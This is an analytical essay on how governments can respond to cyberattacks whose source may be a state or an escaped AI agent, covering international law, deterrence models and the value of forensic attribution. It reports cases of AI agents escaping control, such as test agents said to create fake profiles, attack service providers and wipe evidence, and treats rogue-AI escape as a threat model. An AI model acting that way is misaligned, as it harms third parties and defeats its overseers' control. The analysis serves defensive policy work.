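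A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts the field strength inside to a tenth, so the computers running the AI might survive while the power grid failed. Without communication beforehand, other nuclear powers could not tell the detonations from a pre-emptive nuclear strike and might respond with their own weapons.

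Vermeer considers programs that fight the AI relatively more promising but highly speculative. Some would compete with it for computing power, and others would hunt it down and delete it. A hunting program would have to beat a capable opponent while still obeying its operators, which Vermeer suspects may be impossible. The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence that AI agents could break into the necessary systems, but also that people could lose control of them. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* argues that losing control of agents on a government hacking mission could lead to a direct military confrontation. A hunting program that entered a suspected state's networks could also look like retaliation, even if its only target was the AI.

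Where authorities can identify specific targets, Vermeer thinks local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres or a region, would probably be better. RAND's players also wanted to know which systems they could shut down individually. A local power cut still harms bystanders, but the government can restore power if the suspicion proves wrong.

### Acting abroad without knowing whom to blame

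If the attack comes from a server in another country, a government may want to disable that server. This would normally infringe the other country's sovereignty, although Britain has questioned whether international law contains a sovereignty rule of this kind. If the host country consents, there is no legal problem, which is another reason to ask privately first. Without consent, the government needs a legal justification, and the main ones differ in how much the government must know about the attacker.

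A victim state needs no justification for retorsion, the legal term for acts that are unfriendly but lawful. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) gives the example of the United States expelling diplomats and imposing economic sanctions after Russian interference in the 2016 election, but describes the effect of such acts as limited. Using them against an innocent country may be legal, but the victim could still lose a partner.

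Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a victim state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, they are available only against cyber operations that are legally attributable to a state. If criminals or an escaped company AI carried out the attack, the victim can't justify a countermeasure by treating the attack as the suspected state's own act.

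Self-defence can justify force only against an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, while the United States applies it to any use of force. It is also unsettled whether self-defence covers attacks by groups with no state behind them. The law is even harder to apply to an AI attack that nobody directed. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* treats autonomous systems as tools that people use, so it is unclear whose attack it is when nobody ordered it.

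The plea of necessity does not require the victim to show that any state is responsible. The usual statement of the rule is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). A state can rely on the plea for an otherwise unlawful act only if:

- the act protects an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
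- it is the only way to do so;
- it does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation does not itself exclude the plea;
- the state has not contributed to the emergency.

Several governments accept that a state can plead necessity in response to a cyberattack. CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, collects national positions in *Plea of necessity*. Germany's view is that a state may invoke the plea before establishing where an attack came from, but should keep trying to find out. The Netherlands counts electricity, water and banking as essential interests, and would also consider the plea if nearly the whole internet became inaccessible, even without physical damage. Sweden expects the plea to be available only rarely.

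Necessity covers only what is needed to end the danger, so it might justify disabling a server, but not the retaliation in the original table, which is partly meant to punish.

### Disabling a server near Moscow

*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) applies the conditions to an invented case. Operators of a Norwegian gas pipeline notice dangerous changes in pressure and expect the pipeline to burst within hours. Specialists find a malicious program in the control systems and trace it to a server near Moscow. They don't know who owns the server, but they could destroy it remotely. The safety of the population and the environment would probably count as essential interests, and the danger is plainly imminent.

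It is much harder to show that destroying the server is the only way to prevent the disaster. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, a state cannot plead necessity if it has a lawful alternative, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Courts have applied this condition strictly, and most states that have invoked necessity have failed to meet it. Norway would first have to disconnect the affected systems, repair the flaw or restore backups, if any of these would work in time. Lahmann thinks it should normally notify Russia too, unless that would be futile or make matters worse. Hardening, isolation and a private query, which are sensible first steps anyway, may therefore be legally required before a government acts abroad.

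Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, whom Lahmann discusses, consider the "only way" condition too strict because complex crises call for several measures at once, none of which is the only way by itself. They add that judges rely too easily on hindsight. Lahmann thinks the first point matters less for cyberattacks, which usually have a single source. This is reasonable for an attack from one server, but not for an AI agent running on thousands of machines. Destroying one machine would achieve little, so the government would need the kind of combined response that courts have been reluctant to accept. To address the hindsight problem, Lahmann proposes giving a state the benefit of the doubt if it followed a prepared plan that moved gradually from mild to intrusive measures.

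A government that relies on necessity can know less about the attacker but needs to know more about the server, so Norway also has to consider what else the server does. If a hospital or power company depends on it, destroying it could seriously impair another country's essential interests, in which case the plea would fail. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* similarly notes that shutting down infrastructure that carries communications for a larger region may be lawful towards one state and still wrong others.

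Lawyers also disagree about when a victim has contributed to its own emergency. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, holds that merely failing to protect one's systems does not rule out the plea. Lahmann would rule it out if complete negligence led to the emergency. If an AI escaped from a company in the victim's own country, and the government had knowingly allowed the company to run dangerous tests without adequate safeguards, the country hosting the server could argue that the government had substantially contributed to the emergency.

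If Norway lacks the code to disable the server, it may ask the United States for it. Lahmann finds good arguments for and against allowing an ally to help, but the text of the articles suggests that it may if Norway's own act is lawful. The ally could not destroy the server on Norway's behalf unless the ally faced an emergency of its own. Even if the plea succeeds, the articles leave open whether Norway must pay for the damage.

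The United States has adopted a default for some cases in which attribution is uncertain. Just Security describes a presidential memorandum from the summer of 2026 that sets up a programme in which private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control. Officials are to assume that a group has no connection to a foreign government unless intelligence agencies can clearly show one. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force. The default lets officials act sooner, but the assumption may still be wrong, and if a group does work for a government, that government may treat an operation against the group as an attack on itself.

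## How a response policy changes what attackers do

The loss tables hold the attacker's behavior fixed. That works for a single decision, but states watch how a government responds and plan their next operation accordingly. A response that leads to greater losses today may still be worth choosing if it prevents enough later attacks.

Suppose a government expects ten attacks a year, six directed by a state and four made by undirected AI systems, and cannot tell which are which. With the original table's losses, containing every time gives a total loss of 6 × 40 + 4 × 35 = 380. Always retaliating is worse even if it deters every state-directed attack, because the four strikes on an innocent country alone add up to a loss of 400. If each attack also does 50 points of damage before the government can respond, the total loss under containment rises to 880, and always retaliating gives a smaller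 loss if it cuts state-directed attacks from six to fewer than four.

### The case for fast retaliation

People who favour hitting back quickly argue that unanswered attacks invite more. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) quotes a letter in which a bipartisan group of US senators told the President that the lack of clear consequences had been an "open invitation" to attackers. Some experimental evidence suggests that threats work. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a wargame with 1,090 players in 394 games. Players chose an action, heard any threats from the others, and could then change their minds. After hearing a threat, those preparing a cyberattack were as likely to back down as those preparing a conventional one. Because the threats came before the attack, the result supports announcing a policy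 but doesn't show that a reprisal for one attack prevents the next.

The second premise is that delay looks like weakness, and it may, especially if the victim seems to be losing interest. But a state planning an attack mainly needs to know whether it will eventually be punished. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, write that aggressors are deterred only if they think they might get caught. A late reprisal against the right country is therefore a better deterrent than a quick one against the wrong country, which would show that the victim can't catch its attackers.

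Fast retaliation also requires the victim to be confident enough about who attacked. In the Solar Sunrise case of 1998, according to Baliga and colleagues, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be teenagers. Someone who favours retaliation could fairly reply that the victim can act on less than 76 percent confidence, the threshold from the original table, because that figure ignores the attacks a tougher policy would prevent. Answering this requires a model in which attackers respond to the policy and the defender can blame the wrong attacker.

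### A model with several possible attackers

Baliga and colleagues built such a model. It has one defender and any number of possible attackers, and it runs as follows:

1. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it.
2. The defender sees a signal, which stands for everything it knows about whether an attack happened and where it came from. The signal can miss an attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong attacker.
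3. The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone.

An attacker loses 1 if it is punished and gains x if its attack succeeds, and only the attacker knows x. It attacks if x is larger than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of punishment. If the defender punishes it after 50 percent of its attacks, but also 10 percent of the time when it has done nothing, it attacks whenever x is above 0.4. Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to hold back.

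The defender gains y from punishing a guilty suspect and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. In the original table, retaliation scores 20 points more than containment against a guilty state and 65 points less against an innocent one. Dividing both figures by their sum, 85, gives a y of 0.24 and the same 76 percent threshold as before.

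Suppose a clue appears in 80 percent of state B's attacks and 20 percent of state A's. If both attack equally often, an attack with this clue is 80 percent likely to be B's, and the defender retaliates against B. If A then doubles its attacks, that likelihood falls to 67 percent, and the defender holds back. B can now attack more often because A's attacks make the defender less sure of B's guilt. These numbers are illustrative, but Baliga and colleagues prove that, in general, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, every other attacker attacks at least as often as before. The process stops because B becomes more suspect as its attacks increase relative to A's.

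A government can't deter its rivals one at a time. The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on China and Russia. Baliga and colleagues argue that neglecting other attackers encourages them, which makes China and Russia less likely suspects when an attack occurs. The researchers would direct extra threats at the states that are easiest to deter, such as those whose attacks are easy to identify, even if other states are more aggressive.

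The model leaves out escalation because its attackers never retaliate. A government using it has to include the risk of war in the loss it assigns to punishing the wrong country, as the original table does by setting that loss at 100.

### How better attribution can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that it can backfire when American analysts discover a piece of code that only North Korean attackers use. In their example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and a suspicious signal from its servers appears in 75 percent of attacks and 25 percent of the time when there is no attack. North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose if punished, and the defender retaliates only if guilt is at least 50 percent likely. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, and the defender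 retaliates after two thirds of suspicious signals.

The analysts then learn to find the code, but only in a quarter of attacks. A suspicious signal without the code is now more likely to be a false alarm, because a real attack might well have contained it. The defender always retaliates when it finds the code, but retaliates after only a third of other suspicious signals. In response, North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. The better evidence would have helped the defender if North Korea had kept attacking at the old rate. It does harm only because North Korea reacts, which requires North Korea to have some idea of what the analysts can detect.

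Detecting more attacks can also lead to more attacks when the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. In another invented example, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks but can recognise some Saudi attacks with certainty. It retaliates when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough to punish Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks more, which makes Iran less sure even when the evidence points to Israel. In the new equilibrium, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

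In the model, other improvements always strengthen deterrence, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without making the attackers harder to tell apart.

### What to promise in advance

After an attack, a government considers only whether retaliation is worthwhile now. If it can commit to a response beforehand, for example through a military doctrine, it can also consider the attacks that the commitment will prevent. Baliga and colleagues find that under the best commitment, every attacker attacks less often or equally often. This commitment can require less retaliation after ambiguous evidence, but it never requires less after all kinds of evidence at once.

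In one of their examples, the defender may see a strong signal, which is three times as likely after an attack as without one, or an ambiguous signal, which is equally likely either way. Half of the attacker's opportunities offer a small gain of 0.25, and the rest a large gain of 1. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. An attack then raises the risk of punishment by only 17 percentage points, so the attacker takes every opportunity. The best commitment is to retaliate 75 percent of the time after the strong signal and never after the ambiguous one. An attack now raises the risk by 25 points, which is enough to deter attacks for the small gain. With fewer attacks, an ambiguous signal is more likely to be a false alarm, which is another reason not to act on it.

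In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off", but he would still react very aggressively once the evidence met a high standard of proof. This answers advocates of fast retaliation better than a general plea for caution, because it keeps the threat of retaliation but ties it to evidence that would be unlikely if the accused state were innocent.

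In the model, giving a defender a milder way to retaliate, such as sanctions, can reduce deterrence. A defender who isn't sure of the culprit may choose sanctions where it would otherwise have struck, and a state that expects only sanctions has less to fear. Adding a more destructive weapon to the model, by contrast, helps or at least does no harm. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some objections to threatening nuclear retaliation, such as the danger of making first use seem normal.

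Containment can also deter. Hardening reduces what an attacker can gain, so it can discourage attacks even when the defender cannot identify the attacker. Specialists call this deterrence by denial. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a countermeasure by combining its cost, the damage it prevents and how much it dissuades an attacker. The paper's model has only one attacker, so it cannot show states hiding behind one another. But in the model with several attackers, a measure that lowered x for all of them would reduce attacks by each, and the effect would reinforce itself as each became less able to hide behind the others.

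### An attacker that ignores threats

An AI system acting without orders may not respond to threats at all. Generous and colleagues explain that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a powerful uncontrolled AI is unlikely to do so. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) partly counters this by arguing that defenders who captured the attacking agent, or had a similar one, could inspect it to learn how it would react to their defences or provocations. Inspection might reveal a way to stop a particular agent, but a government could hardly count on that in the first days of a crisis.

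Baliga and colleagues did not apply their model to undirected AI attacks, but it extends easily to them if the AI is treated as an attacker that takes every opportunity, whatever the defender threatens. Suppose a clue appears in 80 percent of a state's attacks and 20 percent of undirected AI attacks, and the government retaliates only above the 76 percent threshold. The clue then leads to retaliation only if the state makes more than about 0.81 attacks for every undirected one. The state can therefore make eight attacks a year without the clue leading to retaliation if there are ten undirected attacks, and 24 if there are thirty. If several states are under suspicion, each is even less suspect and so more tempted to attack.

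A state can hide its attacks only among unexplained ones. If developers admit to twenty of the thirty undirected attacks, ten remain unexplained, and the state can again hide only eight of its own. An AI company that honestly admits to an accidental attack therefore helps deter foreign governments.

States may also create their own cover for attacks. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* argues that governments have strong incentives to use autonomous hacking agents. Each agent that escaped would make it easier to pass off the next deliberate attack as an accident.

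Threats can still influence the people who build and run AI. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Can AI actually go rogue* attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to a badly designed test rather than an independent will, and a developer that expects to be penalized for an escape has a reason to design its tests better. Suppose that each year precautions reduce a developer's payoff by 2 points and lower the chance of a harmful escape from 10 to 2 percent. The precautions are worth taking if the penalty for an escape is above 25 points. If investigators trace only half of escapes to their source, the penalty has to be above 50 points.

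Threatening the country where the attacking machines are located is harder to justify. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake proposed holding governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory, whether or not they approved it. Baliga and colleagues object that location is weak evidence, so a policy based on it would punish many innocent countries. Under Clarke and Knake's proposal, an AI agent that copied itself to machines in thirty countries would make thirty governments responsible for an attack none of them wanted. A fairer policy would require a government to act against such machines once it knows about them.

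### "Our AI escaped"

If a government retaliates against deliberate attacks but shows restraint after accidents, a guilty state has a reason to claim an accident. Suppose a state gains 0.3 from an attack and loses 1 if punished, and the victim normally punishes half of such attacks. The expected loss of 0.5 exceeds the gain, so the state is deterred. If the victim believes the excuse three times out of five, the expected loss falls to 0.2 and the attack becomes worthwhile.

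The excuse is believable because real accidents happen, including to public bodies. Fortune (2026) reports that agents the UK's AI Security Institute was testing created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. If this can happen at a government body set up to test AI systems for safety, a foreign ministry could plausibly claim that a similar accident happened at its country's intelligence service. A state could also prepare the excuse in advance by keeping people out of the operation. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) notes that a state may want to do this anyway to avoid attribution.

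States have hidden behind unofficial attackers before. Baliga and colleagues note that the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee was first attributed to a lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0, before US authorities concluded that Russian security agencies had invented him. An escaped AI would provide better cover than an invented hacker, because investigators could find the real system and still not know whether anyone had ordered the attack.

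Overuse would make the excuse less convincing. In the earlier illustration, an admission had a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an accident. If leniency led states to stage admissions as often as developers make real ones, the ratio would fall to 1 and an admission would no longer be evidence of an accident. A state whose AI had really escaped would then struggle to convince others that it needed help.

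An attacker's doubtful excuse can still be useful to the victim. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expects AI to make it easier to deny involvement in other countries' wars, but accepts that this may also slow escalation. A government that doesn't want a war might publicly accept an excuse it doubts. It would avoid a confrontation now, but other states would learn that the excuse works.

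### Holding operators responsible

Governments could make the excuse that "the AI acted on its own" less useful by holding whoever deploys an AI responsible for the damage it does, whether or not they intended it. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* calls this excuse technically true but beside the point. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) compares this responsibility to ordinary delegation, in which people remain responsible for the foreseeable acts of those they appoint. Malik and colleagues similarly treat a state's deployment of an autonomous system as the act that makes the state responsible.

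The treaty that Nayak and colleagues propose has an exception for well-controlled systems, but the exception would be very hard to use. They score human control from 0 to 1, based on how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the system, and how much time it has to intervene. The required score rises with the probability that the target is civilian. It is 0.98 for hospitals, water and power systems, and even their hypothetical well-governed system scores only 0.91. The weights are illustrative, but a rule this strict would leave almost no room for the excuse after an attack on civilian infrastructure, provided the rule also covered acts outside the system's authorisation.

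If accidents carry the same penalty as deliberate attacks, however, operators have little reason to admit them. Suppose an operator that stays silent faces a penalty of 40 if investigators trace the attack, and they have a 50 percent chance of doing so. Its expected penalty for silence is 20, so it will stay silent if the penalty for an admitted accident is also 40, but come forward if that penalty is below 20. If a deliberate attack is worth 10 to a state, though, a penalty below 10 would let the state attack, claim an accident and still gain. A penalty between 10 and 20 encourages honest operators to come forward without making the false excuse profitable.

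No such charge exists if the attack is worth 30, because the state would gain even by staying silent. If investigators could trace 90 percent of attacks, the expected penalty for silence would be 36, so a charge of 33 would be more than the attack is worth but less than the penalty for silence. Better tracing therefore allows leniency towards honest operators without rewarding dishonest ones. But no charge would be enough for an attack worth more than the largest penalty anyone could impose.

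A state whose AI causes harm should have to pay compensation, but it should not face a military reprisal. A strike would alienate the state best placed to stop the AI. Threatening to strike any such state would also discourage the admission the victim's government most needs, that the AI belongs to that state. The victim's government can ask for help immediately and leave compensation until the emergency is over.

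Holding owners responsible regardless of intent can also mean punishing an owner whose AI was hijacked, for an attack it neither ordered nor could easily have prevented. Exempting hijacked systems would let owners avoid responsibility again, this time by claiming a hijacking. But without an exemption, an outsider could get a rival punished by hijacking the rival's AI.

### Provocation by a third party

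An outsider may want to start a war, not just get a rival punished. Baliga warned in Kellogg Insight that anyone hoping to start a war between the United States and China has good reason to stage a hack that looks Chinese. Most attackers who imitate another country want to avoid punishment, but a provocateur wants the victim to retaliate against that country, and a policy of fast retaliation makes that more likely.

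Some countries are easier to frame than others. Baliga and colleagues find that an attacker trying to hide tends to imitate states that are more aggressive, easier to detect and identify, or easier to copy. A provocateur would also do well to frame such a state, because the victim will readily believe it is guilty. A state can also benefit from its own bad reputation, since it can plausibly claim that it was framed.

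Exposing the provocateur may not be enough to stop a conflict. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) studies two leaders who each choose between a hawkish and a peaceful action without knowing how willing the other is to fight. If the loss from being caught unprepared is larger than the gain from a surprise attack, each leader is more inclined to be hawkish when the other seems likely to be. Suppose a hawkish action lowers a leader's payoff by 35, catching a peaceful rival off guard raises it by 20, and being caught unprepared lowers it by 60. The leader then prefers to be hawkish once the chance of a hawkish rival is above 37.5 percent. A provocation that raises this chance from 25 to 50 percent would make the leader switch from the peaceful action to the hawkish one.

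In this model, the provocateur succeeds even though both leaders know exactly what it wants. It provokes only when the leader on its own side would otherwise stay peaceful but can be frightened into acting aggressively. The rival expects this and becomes more hawkish, which justifies the fear. Even the absence of a provocation increases tension, because it suggests that the leader is not one of these nervous moderates and so is more likely to be a hawk. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, but neither gains by ignoring it alone, and one who does may look weak.

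Baliga and Sjöström's examples are physical provocations. In December 2001, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face India. A cyber provocateur would also have the advantage of hiding its identity, although it might misjudge the leaders it hoped to manipulate. Baliga and Sjöström also find that a hawkish provocateur cannot manipulate leaders who back down when they expect the other side to be hawkish.

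A victim can make provocation less rewarding by containing the damage and waiting for evidence that would be hard to forge. It can announce its standard of proof before any attack, so that rivals have less reason to think it is waiting out of fear.

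## What better attribution is worth

A government that waits for evidence should have some idea what that evidence is worth. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs of RAND's exercise suggested investing in faster analysis and attribution of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Players also wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was accidental or intended by someone. The value of either capability depends on how the answer would change the government's response, so the government can estimate that value before any evidence arrives.

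### The value of certainty

The value of information is the fall in expected loss from learning something before choosing. With perfect information, the government would learn for certain who attacked. If p is the probability of a state-directed attack, then:

value of perfect information = lowest expected loss without it − [p × lowest loss if state-directed + (1 − p) × lowest loss if undirected AI]

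In the illustrative two-column table, containment has the lowest expected loss at even odds, 37.5. A government that knew the truth would retaliate against a guilty state, with a loss of 20, or cooperate against an undirected AI, with a loss of 10. The two cases are equally likely, so its expected loss with perfect information is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. Certainty is therefore worth 37.5 − 15 = 22.5 points. This equals containment's average regret (20 under one hypothesis and 25 under the other), because certainty would let the government avoid that regret.

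The idea goes back at least to 1959, when Schlaifer measured the value of information by its expected monetary benefit, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. Raiffa and Schlaifer later used the increase in expected utility, while Howard used the most a decision maker should pay. All three measures agree here because the example treats every point of loss as equally bad. If the hundredth point mattered more than the tenth, Raiffa and Schlaifer's measure and Howard's could differ on which of two ministries would gain more from an investigation.

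The value of perfect information is also the most that any investigation can be worth. At even odds, no investigation, however good, can justify more than 22.5 points of extra loss.

### Three forensic tests

Real tests make mistakes. To value one, the government takes each possible result, updates its probability by Bayes' rule and finds the best response to the updated probability. It then averages the expected losses, weighting each by how likely that result is:

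value of a test = lowest expected loss without it − sum over results of (probability of the result × lowest expected loss after it)

Suppose a forensic laboratory offers a test that indicates either a state-directed attack or an undirected AI, and is equally accurate in both cases. If the two explanations are equally likely before the test, the two results are too. The table compares three such tests, using illustrative accuracies, with the expected loss of the best response in brackets.

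| Test is right | If it points to a state | If it points to an AI | Expected loss with the test | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of the time | Probability 80 percent: retaliate (36) | Probability 20 percent: cooperate (24) | 30 | 7.5 |
| 70 percent of the time | Probability 70 percent: contain (38.5) | Probability 30 percent: cooperate (31) | 34.75 | 2.75 |
| 60 percent of the time | Probability 60 percent: contain (38) | Probability 40 percent: contain (37) | 37.5 | 0 |

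The 60 percent test moves the probability of a state-directed attack up or down by ten points, but it is worth nothing because the government would contain the damage after either result. Information has value only if it could move the government's belief across a threshold probability, which in this table is 38 or 76 percent. Starting from even odds, a test has to be right more than about 62 percent of the time before a result pointing to an AI changes the response, and more than about 76 percent of the time before a result pointing to a state does.

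Improving a laboratory's accuracy from 50 to 60 percent therefore adds nothing, while improving it from 80 to 90 percent would double the test's value from 7.5 to 15 points. But officials shouldn't dismiss weak tests one at a time, because two tests that are worthless alone can be useful together. If two 60 percent tests err independently and both point to an AI, the probability of a state-directed attack falls to 31 percent, and the government should cooperate. The pair is therefore worth 1.3 points.

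### Testing when confidence is already high

If analysts already put the probability of a state-directed attack at 80 percent, retaliation is the best response, with an expected loss of 36. A minister might reasonably ask why anyone should run another test.

The 80 percent test would support the suspicion 68 percent of the time, raising the probability of a state attack to 94 percent. The other 32 percent of the time it would point to an AI, lowering that probability to 50 percent and making containment the best response. The expected loss with the test is 0.68 × 24.7 + 0.32 × 37.5 = 28.8, so the test saves 7.2 points before subtracting the extra loss from acting later. That is almost as much as it saves at even odds. The test usually wouldn't change the response, but when it did, it would often prevent a strike on an innocent country.

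Weak tests are worth more when the probability that the attacker is a state is 80 percent than when it is 50 percent, because 80 percent is close to a threshold where the best response changes. At 80 percent, a test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth 1.4 points, and one that is right 70 percent of the time is worth 4.3. A test that is right 80 percent of the time is worth nothing if the probability is already so high or low that the result wouldn't change the response. Above about 93 percent, the government would retaliate even if this test pointed to an AI, and below about 14 percent it would cooperate even if the test pointed to a state.

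### Containment as a substitute for knowledge

Attribution would be worth more to a government that could not contain the damage. At even odds, its best response would be to cooperate, with an expected loss of 45. Certainty would then be worth 30 points instead of 22.5, and the 80 percent test would be worth 15 instead of 7.5. Containment and information are partial substitutes because both protect against retaliating when the government should have cooperated, or cooperating when it should have retaliated.

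Having both containment and the test is worth less than the sum of their separate values. Containment alone lowers the expected loss from 45 to 37.5, and the 80 percent test alone lowers it to 30. With both, the loss is still 30, because the government uses containment only while it waits for the result, then either retaliates or cooperates. With the 70 percent test, containment remains useful after the result because it is the best response if the test points to a state.

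How much to spend on attribution therefore depends on how well containment works. The 80 percent test would be worth 12.5 points if containment's losses were 5 points higher under both hypotheses, but only 3.5 points if they were 5 points lower.

Finding out how well containment works can also be valuable, even if it reveals nothing about the attacker. Suppose containment is equally likely to work as the table assumes or to have losses 20 points higher. On average, it is then slightly worse than cooperation. If engineers could find out beforehand whether it works, the expected loss would fall by 3.75 points, from 45 to 41.25.

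### A certain answer to part of the question

"Perfect information" means knowing for certain which column of the table applies. An investigation may instead establish something else, such as whose system acted, which Malik and colleagues treat separately from who gave the order.

If an AI did not carry out the attack, a state directed it, since the table has only two hypotheses. Knowing for certain whether an AI carried out the attack is worth 7.5 points at even odds if states use AI for half of their attacks. If they use it for nine in ten, knowing is worth only 1 point, because attacks by human hackers are rare and finding an AI is weak evidence about who ordered the attack. As states hand more of their operations to AI, even a perfect detector of AI attacks will lose most of its value for choosing a response.

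Traces of an AI may also come from more than one intruder. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that used the progress a different model had already made in breaking into a system. An investigator who correctly identified the first model could still be wrong about which one did the damage.

### When nobody can agree on a probability

All these values depend on a starting probability. If ministers cannot agree on one, they might compare worst cases instead, and the value of a test then depends on when they make that comparison.

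Suppose the ministers wait for the result of the 80 percent test and then choose the response with the smallest worst loss. A result that points to a state doesn't rule out an undirected AI, because the test is sometimes wrong, and without a starting probability the ministers can't calculate how likely it is to be wrong this time. They must still consider both columns, so they contain, and the worst loss is 40, as it was before the test. The same happens if the result points to an AI. Under this approach, even a test that was right 99 percent of the time wouldn't help. Only a test that was always right would reduce the worst loss, to 20.

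The alternative is to judge a whole rule for using the test before the result is known. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* explains that Abraham Wald evaluated such a rule by its average loss over the possible results, calculated separately under each hypothesis. Take the rule "retaliate if the test points to a state, cooperate if it points to an AI":

- if the attack was state-directed, the average loss is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32
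- if it was an undirected AI attack, the average loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28

Following the test thus lowers the worst loss from 40 to 32 and the worst regret from 25 to 18. Manski proved that the regret of such a rule is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss from making it. Here, that gives 0.2 × 60 = 12 for a state-directed attack and 0.2 × 90 = 18 for an undirected one. Following the 70 percent test would lower the worst loss to 38 but raise the worst regret to 27, so a government that uses minimax regret should ignore it and contain.

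### Which worst case suits a single crisis

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain the disagreement by imagining a bookie who wants the decision maker to lose as much as possible. If the bookie must set the probabilities before anyone sees the evidence, the decision maker does best by averaging over the possible results. If the bookie can set them after seeing the evidence, the decision maker does best by assuming the worst case at that point.

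In the cabinet's situation, the attack has already happened, and the result of a test can't change who carried it out. Averaging over the possible results therefore suits a single crisis better than assuming a bookie who could wait for the result. That bookie would make the attacker an AI whenever the test pointed to a state, and a state whenever it pointed to an AI, so the test would always be wrong. The average covers the ways that one test could turn out, so it doesn't require a long series of crises.

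This argument assumes that investigators know the test's error rate and that the attacker can't control the result. A skilled forger who knows which clues the laboratory relies on can make the test wrong much more than a fifth of the time. Against such an attacker, the pessimistic approach is reasonable, and the government may do best to choose containment regardless of the test result.

The government also has to follow the rule after seeing the test result. If the test points to a state, a minister could object that the losses after the opposite result no longer matter, and that a mistaken strike would now mean a loss of 100. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, let a hypothesis count to a greater or lesser degree, but they hold that when minimax regret is applied to rules in advance, data should not change that degree. The evidence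 then affects the response only through the rule. A cabinet that expects to abandon its rule and contain anyway gains nothing from the test and shouldn't wait for it.

Information can even do harm if the person deciding prepares for the worst case after receiving it. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, somebody has to predict a quantity that is 1 with probability two thirds and otherwise 0. She then makes an observation but has no idea how it relates to the quantity, so the probability of a 1 given what she has seen could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. To guard against the worst case, she guesses at random and has a one in two chance of being wrong. If she had ignored the observation and predicted 1, the chance would have been one in three.

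A cabinet that put the probability of a state-directed attack at 80 percent could make the same mistake with an anonymous tip. If it couldn't tell what the tip meant and so treated every probability as possible, it would switch from retaliation to containment. On its original estimate, that switch would raise the expected loss from 36 to 39. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) similarly find that information can have negative value, depending on the decision maker's attitude to ambiguity.

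Ministers who agree on a range are better placed than ministers with no probability. Suppose they put the probability that the attacker is a state between 40 and 60 percent, and judge each response by its worst expected loss after the 80 percent test. If the test points to an AI, the range becomes 14 to 27 percent and they cooperate. If it points to a state, the range becomes 73 to 86 percent and they still contain. With a starting range of 30 to 80 percent, they would contain after either result, so the test would be useless to them. Narrowing the range beforehand can therefore make a later test worth running. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) identifies a class of problems in which decision makers who take the worst case after the result still value a more informative test at least as highly as a less informative one.

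### Comparing sources of evidence

Intelligence agencies have long had to judge which facts are worth most. In *A Value for Information*, a Cold War CIA paper, Oldham asked whether the United States would gain more from knowing the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or of Soviet interceptors. The answer affected which collection systems the government should buy and how it should use them.

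Some tests can be compared without knowing the losses or probabilities involved. If adding random noise to one test's results would turn it into another test, the first test is at least as good for any decision, for anyone who maximises expected utility. For example, reversing one in six results of the 80 percent test at random would turn it into the 70 percent test, so nobody should prefer the 70 percent test at the same price.

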